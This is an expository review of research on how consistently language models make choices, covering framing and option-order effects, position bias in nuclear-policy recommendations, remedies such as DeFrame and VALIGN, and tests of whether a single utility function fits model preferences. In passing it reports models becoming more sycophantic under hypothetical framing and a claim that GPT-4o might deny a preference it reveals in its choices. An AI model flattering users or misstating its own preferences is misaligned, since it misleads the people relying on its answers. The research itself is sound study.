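A model might answer a general question the same way every time and still not follow that answer in a particular case. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, tested this with 23 general questions, each paired with several concrete scenarios. They asked each general question in ten wordings to estimate how often the model favoured a principle, then measured how often its choices in the scenarios followed the same principle. The deviation is the difference between the two:

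D = |P(principle in context) − P(principle in general)|

The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of this comparison because it gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions.

Many of the scenarios change the facts as well as the wording. GPT agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to avoid five. If swerving meant hitting two people instead of one, it chose not to swerve. Accepting one death to save five doesn't commit anyone to accepting two, although a strict utilitarian would swerve in both cases.

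Other general questions don't ask for a principle. One asks whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is about human behaviour. Comparing the related scenarios with each other is more revealing. GPT chose the better-looking, lower-earning partner when it played Peter and the plainer, higher-earning one when it played Kate, though Peter and Kate had the same looks and income. When asked to explain the second choice, it talked about compatibility and didn't mention gender.

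Gu and colleagues also calculated the KL divergence between general and contextual answers. It was higher for GPT (0.70) than for Gemini (0.42), which they interpret as a deeper change in GPT's internal reasoning. But they calculated the divergence from the same answers as the deviation, and it simply gives more weight to departures from near-certainty. A fall from 99% to 79% gives a divergence of 0.46, while a fall from 70% to 50% gives 0.09.

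Comparisons between models may be more stable than their scores. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (*GYROval*, 2026) gave 20 models choices between two defensible actions that reflect different cultural values. Changing the topic, the assigned role, the language or the temperature moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in broadly the same order.

### The second of two options

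Option order affects recommendations as well as factual answers. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 nuclear policy scenarios. They made 9,514 prompts from these by changing which country was making the decision and adding some sentences. Each model answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 1, with the options in a new random order each time.

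In the arms-control scenarios, a model had to choose between cooperating with an agreement and refusing. With random orders, a model that ignored position would choose the first and second options equally often. Five of the models did the following:

| Model | Chose the first option | Chose the second option | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 65% | 31 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 63% | 27 points |
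| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 55% | 9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

When both orders are equally common, the last column shows the average change in an option's chance of being chosen when that option moves from first place to second. Moving "cooperate" to second place therefore made GPT-5.2 about 24 percentage points more likely to recommend cooperation.

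The effect was smaller in other scenarios. In crisis-escalation scenarios with five options, each position received 17–23% of a model's answers (an even split would be 20%). In non-proliferation scenarios with three options, each received 27–39%. When asked whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, every model's answers were split almost exactly evenly across positions. But the models advised against it in at least 99% of responses, so even a strong position bias would hardly have shown.

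Jensen and colleagues conclude that these differences aren't a major concern. That is reasonable for their own results, because random ordering puts each option in every position. But an official who asked GPT-5.2 once about an arms-control agreement would see only one order, which could affect the answer. All five answers agreed on 65% of arms-control prompts and 43% of escalation prompts, and the disagreement on the rest reflects both option order and ordinary sampling.

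Position bias can also hide a preference. When each pair is shown in both orders, a model that always picks the first text gives each text one win, which pulls the overall score towards 50%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines choices between human-written and model-written texts. The share of items decided by order ranged from 8% to 84% across 27 runs, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time on items where it picked the same text in both orders.

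Averaging over models can likewise hide position bias. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models cultural dilemmas with ten possible responses and reports negligible position bias. But when models chose the response associated with Confucian Asia, it was listed first 15.6% of the time, against an expected 10%. The analysis pools all 17 models, so opposite biases could have cancelled out.

### Honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

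Rewording could also change the results of tests for bad behaviour. In 2026, participants in a training programme on AI safety spent five days testing this on 14 models. They used existing tests of honesty and of willingness to persuade people of harmful things, and wrote their own test of sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini produced 26 variations of each prompt, from typos to changes of tone, and LLM judges scored the replies.

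To control for chance, the team ran each original prompt 20 times and compared the effect of rewording with the differences between these identical runs. On the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost all the models' scores more than repetition did. The same was true of most models on the other two tests, but less clearly.

However, the project was very small. It used only seven original prompts (two for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy) and ran each variation four times. A model's honesty score under one variation therefore came from eight replies, each marked honest or dishonest. If a model is honest half the time, chance alone gives that score a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. With 26 variations and 14 models, some large changes were almost certain to appear.

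The team called the data noisy and found no general link between a model's capability and its sensitivity, or between the kind of rewording and the size of its effect. The one consistent result was that presenting a prompt as hypothetical made models more sycophantic. The effect was smaller in more capable models, but most of that trend came from a few weak Llama models. Calling a situation hypothetical arguably changes the request, since flattery does less harm when nobody will act on it.

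### Attempts to reduce framing effects

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, tried to make models equally fair under positive and negative wordings. They define framing disparity as a model's bias score on positively worded prompts minus its score on negatively worded ones. Their main test, BBQ, describes two people from different social groups and asks, for example, which is good or bad at something. The description doesn't contain the answer, so the right reply is "Unknown". A positive bias score means that the answers followed the stereotype. On questions about disability, Llama-3.2-3B scored −13 with positive wording and 28 with negative wording, a disparity of −41.

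DeFrame adds three steps to the model's first answer:

1. The model rewrites the question with the opposite framing.
2. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly.
3. It revises its first answer according to the guideline.

The method reduced framing disparity on BBQ by 92% and bias by 93% across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It uses four model calls per question.

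Much of the gain came from asking the model to check and revise its answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, this step alone lowered the bias score for disability from 7.0 to 1.5, and the full method lowered it to 0.2. Consistency is relatively easy to achieve on BBQ, because a model that always replied "Unknown" would have no bias and no disparity. Results were weaker on open-ended requests involving stereotypes, where "Unknown" wasn't an option. The gap between the harmful-response rates for positive and negative wordings fell only from 3.1 to 1.7 points.

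Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, studied choices that are harder to settle, such as moral dilemmas and conflicts between family and work. They reworded about 24,000 scenarios in three ways. One appealed to particular values, another stressed short-term or long-term consequences, and the third made an option more vivid. They aimed the rewording at changing the model's original choice, for instance by describing the option it had rejected more vividly. Ordinary paraphrases served as a control. The table shows the share of choices that changed:

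| Model | Values | Paraphrase | Time | Paraphrase | Vividness | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 18% | 30% | 23% | 17% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 22% | 38% | 20% | 14% | 14% |

The rewordings with the largest effects also seem to change the content most. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which removes the claim that the post is harmful. Emphasising long-term effects can likewise add information about when something will happen. Vividness is closer to a pure change of style, and it changed no more choices than ordinary paraphrase did.

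Their remedy, VALIGN, intervenes inside the model. A prompt first tells the model to rely on its core values. VALIGN then adds a vector w to the hidden state h at one layer, taken from the model's answer to a question about what it values. Finally, it removes the four directions v₁ to v₄ along which changes of time frame and vividness had moved the hidden state most:

h′ = (h + αw) − Σ [(h + αw) · vᵢ] vᵢ

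where α sets the strength of the added vector. Averaged over the three kinds of framing, the share of changed choices fell from 29% to 13% for Llama, from 22% to 18% for Mistral and from 32% to 21% for Qwen.

Instructing the models to be objective raised the share to 51–53% in all three. Hwang and colleagues say that such instructions amplify framing effects. But two coin tosses also disagree half the time, so the instruction may have made the models' answers close to random in this set-up. VALIGN requires access to a model's hidden states, which users of closed models don't have.

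### Indifference or information?

A model that changes its choice may be indifferent between the options. If two options are equally good, choosing one under the first wording and the other under the second is not incoherent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this explanation, finding that position bias is concentrated in choices between options of similar utility. Similarly, in the nuclear benchmark, order mattered most in arms control, where models were often divided, and not at all where they nearly always gave the same advice.

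Low temperatures can make near-indifference look like a strong preference. Suppose A leads B by 0.5 logits under one wording and trails by 0.5 under another. At a temperature of 1, the model would choose A 62% of the time under the first wording and 38% under the second. At 0.1, the temperature in the voting study, those figures would be 99.3% and 0.7%. The complete reversal by the Mistral models could therefore come from a fairly small change in their probabilities at a temperature of 1.

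Indifference is a less convincing explanation for the effect of value-laden framing in *Framing Matters*. For Qwen, 36% of choices both changed and shifted in probability by at least 15 percentage points, compared with 18% under ordinary paraphrase. Improving one option slightly would be a better test of indifference. An agent that is indifferent between a sure $50 and a gamble should take the sure option under every wording once it rises to $55, so a choice that still depends on the wording would rule out indifference. Neither the voting study nor the opinion study included such a test.

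An agent could also fail this test because it has no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same problem in the people whose judgements developers use to train language models. Drawing on survey research, they distinguish genuine preferences from ones that people construct on the spot and from answers with no opinion behind them. A genuine preference should stay the same over time and under equivalent wordings, fit with related attitudes and predict what the person does. In one dataset, removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts on whether content was harmful. By their standard, a model that reverses its answer may have no preference on the question, which is a milder criticism than saying it has two contradictory ones.

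The other defence is that the wording carried information, which fits several of these experiments well. The vote on survival may indicate how others will choose, and some opinion paraphrases ask about a different policy. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 8 points more often when Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that a country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. A human adviser might also respond to that information.

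This defence works poorly for option order. Most models in the arms-control test favoured the second option, which doesn't fit a guess that people tend to list the better option first. The models may have been indifferent between the options. But a user who is firmly advised to refuse an agreement can't tell from the reply that the model might have firmly recommended signing it if the options had been reversed.

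## Can a model's choices be summed up by one utility function?

A model's choices can vary with wording and option order but still follow a stable ranking on average. To test for this, researchers combine a model's choices across several wordings and orders and check whether a single utility function fits them. A function that fits should also predict choices the model hasn't made yet. In 2025, researchers reported a good fit for large models, but studies from 2026 found inconsistencies that the earlier tests had missed.

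### Fitting a utility function

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open and five proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each prompt described two outcomes, A and B, and asked the model which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with one letter. In most experiments, the researchers ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. They also swapped the two outcomes and pooled the answers from both orders.

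To turn the pooled answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), as though the language model valued x slightly differently each time. The outcome with the higher draw wins, so the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If both variances are 0.5, a lead of 0.5 in mean utility gives a 69% chance of choosing x, and a lead of 2 gives 98%. A program searches for the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

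The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. Tossing a coin for every choice would give 25%. Even a model that ranked three outcomes consistently but followed its ranking only 90% of the time would give 9%, so the largest models must have ranked outcomes consistently and rarely departed from their rankings.

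Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. They also estimate from the fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though it might deny this preference if asked directly. Such exchange rates depend on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order.

### What averaging over both orders can hide

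Suppose a language model chooses X every time X comes first and 20% of the time when X comes second. Pooling the two orders gives 60%, which the Thurstonian model treats as a mild preference for X. If each option's utility has a variance of 0.5, X's mean utility would be 0.25 higher than the other option's. A language model that chose X 60% of the time in either order would get the same utilities. Critics objected that option order sometimes affects the answer more than the outcomes do, and that averaging hides this.

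The cycle rate can also miss the effect of option order. If a model's choice between x and y depends entirely on their order, pooling the two orders equally gives each option 50% of the choices. If the model also always prefers both to z, these three options can't form a cycle.

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues reply that order effects are a way of expressing indifference. A model that must answer A or B but prefers neither outcome may always give the same letter. GPT-4o answered A when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and still answered A when the two were swapped. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Combining the answers from both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, also made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices across many models.

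The car example shows that a large enough difference in value can outweigh the effect of an option's letter. But it includes no amount between $3,000 and $10,000, so it doesn't test for indifference by slightly improving one option. The better predictions aren't conclusive either, because cancelling out an ordinary bias towards A would also improve them.

Pooling the two orders can also understate a preference if the cause is an ordinary position bias. Suppose the model chooses X 99% of the time when X comes first and 20% when it comes second. If position adds a fixed amount to an option's logit, much as PriDe assumes for option letters, the model would choose X about 83% of the time without the bias, but pooling gives about 60%.

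*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found a link between position bias and options having similar utilities, which partly supports the explanation that position bias reflects indifference. However, the models with the most severe position bias also did worst on another requirement of rational choice, that adding an irrelevant option should not change preferences among the others.

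Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's utilities stayed the same when the prompt changed. They translated it into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the question and replaced the labels A and B with others such as "Red" and "Blue". The utilities remained highly correlated. But only the translations put the outcomes into different words, and none of the changes resembled describing the same result as either 200 people saved or 400 people dying. The correlation across very different outcomes could also be high even if similar outcomes changed order.

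### Better versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a test that doesn't require two descriptions to mean the same thing. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle:

improved A ≻ A ≻ B ≻ improved A

The researchers took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a "ladder" from worst to best. One ladder runs from a faint flicker of contentment, through the original "A human is happy for ten minutes", to the most intense happiness of a person's life. The researchers kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 recovered its intended order.

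They then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order at temperature 0. Each ladder and alternative therefore gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves. On average, models chose the better of two versions from the same ladder 97.3% of the time, but only 59.5% of the curves never fell. The table shows six of the 16 configurations:

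| Model | Chose the better version | Curves that never fell | Curves with a significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, no reasoning | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |

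The 59.5% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a single dip in six steps makes the whole curve fail. If dips were independent, a dip in about one of every 12 steps would produce this figure. Some dips also aren't cycles. For example, if the win rate falls from 95% to 85%, the model still prefers the improved outcome to the alternative.

The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always chose the alternative, no matter how happy the human was, would get a perfect score. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose average win rate hardly changed between the worst and best versions. It had the highest share of curves that never fell but the lowest share with a significant upward trend.

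Wording may have caused some of the dips. MINT, the lab behind the study, gives an example in its web presentation *Incoherent Values?*, where the model chooses between human happiness and saving one alligator from death. GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose happiness less often for the fourth version than for the third, and less often for the seventh than for the sixth. The third version is a 22-word description of mild happiness, and the fourth is the original seven-word sentence. A model that favoured detailed descriptions could produce the first dip even if it valued the happier outcome more. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that sensitivity to framing may be a cause.

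### Cycles with the wording held fixed

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for inconsistencies that wording and order couldn't explain. They gave seven open models every pair within each of four sets of 50 items. The models had to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random labels.

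Chawla and colleagues test a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. For nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large to be explained by a single ranking with equal random noise on every item. The violations remained significant for every model and task when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, so wording and order can't be the only causes.

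This doesn't rule out the Thurstonian model in every case, because that model lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.3 and 0.3. Under the model, x is chosen over y 63% of the time, y over z 99% and x over z only 75%, which violates the condition even though the means form one ranking. But the Thurstonian model can't produce a cycle of majority choices, since the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B produced such a cycle when it usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

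Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

- x ≻ y ≻ z
- y ≻ z ≻ x
- z ≻ x ≻ y

Every ranking is coherent, but overall the model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x two thirds of the time each. The same thing can happen when a group of people votes. In their statistical model, each comparison uses ranking k with probability πₖ. The chance of then choosing item i over item j is

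αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))

where θᵢₖ is the score of item i in ranking k and αₖ is the chance of choosing at random.

In most cases, this mixture of rankings predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. In the runaway-car task, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.9 is doubtful because the method allowed at most five rankings and, in tests on artificial data, did poorly at recovering five.

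Separate rankings don't have to reflect separate values. When comparing city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third out of 50 in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion about Denver than a difference in values. Several rankings also can't explain every transitivity violation. The mixture reduced to one ranking for Gemma 4 31B in three of the four tasks, although the model's choices had failed the transitivity test in those tasks too.

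### Two ways to ask about price

Some software has a language model read a person's description of what they want and estimate what they would pay. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates fit one utility function in dollars. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item. They also presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

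If U(x) is the dollar value of item x and p is its price, the offer is worth U(x) − p. For a second item y at price q, the price change should therefore be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $300 for one flight and $400 for another, and the flights cost $220 and $360. The first flight is then worth $80 more than its price and the second $40 more, so the second would have to be $40 cheaper to match the first. If the model's answer is instead that the second could cost $10 more and still match the first, its answers differ by $50 and favour different flights.

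Ford and colleagues tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, using three customer descriptions for each product, and asked every question 15 times. For every model, no single utility function fitted all of its average answers. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on all nine combinations of product and customer. Qwen 3.6 27B failed on four, but this may be because its answers varied too much between calls for the test to detect more failures. Its hotel answers had the worst fit of any model, with a typical error of 45% of the price.

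Typical errors were 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19–45% for hotels. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave reliably different values in 42–88% of comparisons, but led to clear preferences for opposite offers in only 2–13%. A program used only to pick the better offer would therefore be wrong much less often than one that relies on the dollar amounts.

Some disagreement could be reasonable, because a customer with only $500 might be willing to spend all of it on either of two hotel rooms and still prefer one. The formula leaves out budget limits, as Ford and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't ask people the same questions, and people's stated prices can depend on framing too. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the results provide little evidence about any preferences of their own.

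### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) tested whether fitted utilities predict anything besides more choices of the same kind. They fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, using outcomes such as policies and numbers of lives saved in different countries. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

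The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They were told that if the text won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. LLM judges compared pairs of texts, one written for each kind of outcome, without seeing the incentive. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance (95% interval 48.7–53.6%). Its win rate was no higher when the two outcomes differed more in utility.

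The models could do better work, and the judges could recognise it. Judges preferred texts written after an explicit appeal for effort to those written without one in 76.8% of comparisons. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced the better text 61.2% of the time. When the prompt offered to fund something harmful, the resulting text beat one written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, so the incentive did affect the models' work.

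This doesn't make the models' choices incoherent, since a translator may prefer one charity to another and still work equally carefully for both. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities had some influence outside two-way choices. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time. But the results of Zhou and Ackerman are a good reason not to treat a fitted utility function as a measure of what motivates a model.

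### Reasoning and post-training

Reasoning before answering often makes choices more coherent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models kept more closely to the four axioms of expected utility theory, which include transitivity. In the ladder experiment, reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell from 25% to 58% for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 54% to 74% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 41% to 59% for the full GPT-5.4.

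The effect was smaller or absent in other models. The share rose from 76% to 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 72% to 74% for Nemotron-3-Super, but fell from 80% to 71% for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The GPT-5.4 models could output only 150–200 tokens when reasoning, compared with 3,000 for these three, so it's unclear how much reasoning they could complete. Reasoning didn't remove the gap that Zhou and Ackerman found either. When they allowed reasoning on the essay task, preferred outcomes still didn't improve the writing.

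Ajayi and colleagues found that larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B roughly matched the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on.

The evidence on post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, is weaker than it looks. Only 10% of the GLM-4.5 base model's curves rose or stayed level throughout, compared with 71–80% for the post-trained version. MINT presents this as strong support for the view that base models contain many possible personas and that post-training selects among them. But the researchers scored the base model by its token probabilities and the other models by the letters they wrote. Probabilities almost never tie exactly, so the base model's curves had to rise at every step to meet the criterion, while the other models' curves could meet it with flat stretches. By a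 less strict measure, the base model's curves were almost as close to a steady trend as any other model's, and 87% of them had a significant upward trend.

### Penalties for incoherent choices

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes measuring incoherence as a number that developers could report as a test result or add to a training loss. The method needs no answer key and relies instead on theorems that state exactly when some utility function, some set of probabilities, or a combination of the two could explain a set of responses. If the number is zero, no other test of the same responses can show them to be irrational by that standard.

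The first penalty, which concerns probabilities, is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked from betting against the model. If a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, someone who bets against both at those odds, with half a dollar on each, gains five cents whatever the weather, so the penalty is 0.05.

The second concerns purchases. Suppose a model has $10 to spend when bread costs $2 and cheese costs $1, and it buys four loaves and two cheeses. When the prices are swapped, it buys two loaves and four cheeses. Each time, it spends $10 when the other basket would have cost $8. No utility function that always favours having more can explain both purchases. The penalty is the share of the budget that a tester must ignore before the contradiction disappears, which here is 20%. Andrews cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3.5's average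 penalty was below 0.3%, but the experiment involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

The third penalty applies to beliefs and preferences together. The model divides money among possible events, and one set of probabilities and one utility function must explain all its allocations.

Andrews presents no experiments with these penalties and stresses that coherence isn't enough for good behaviour. A model that always spent half its budget on each good would incur no purchase penalty, whatever its user needed.

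The penalties also depend on which options the designer treats as the same. Andrews suggests writing a formal problem, describing it in several ways and counting violations between the descriptions, which assumes that every description presents the same options. Andrews would also give the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as weather forecaster, and require consistency only within that role. If a description carries useful evidence, as "success rate" can for a research team, the penalty could train a model to ignore it. If the designer instead treated every description as a different option, the penalties would never apply to framing effects.

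Even when the designer gets the equivalences right, the purchase penalty can miss a framing effect. If a model gives the same event a probability of 0.6 under one wording and 0.5 under another, the first penalty is again 0.05. But suppose the model has $10 to spend, bread costs $2 and cheese costs $1. It buys four loaves and two cheeses under one wording, and two loaves and six cheeses under the other. Both baskets cost $10, so a shopper who was indifferent between them could buy either, and the purchase penalty is zero. To detect the effect of the wording, the tester has to add other budgets that rule out indifference.
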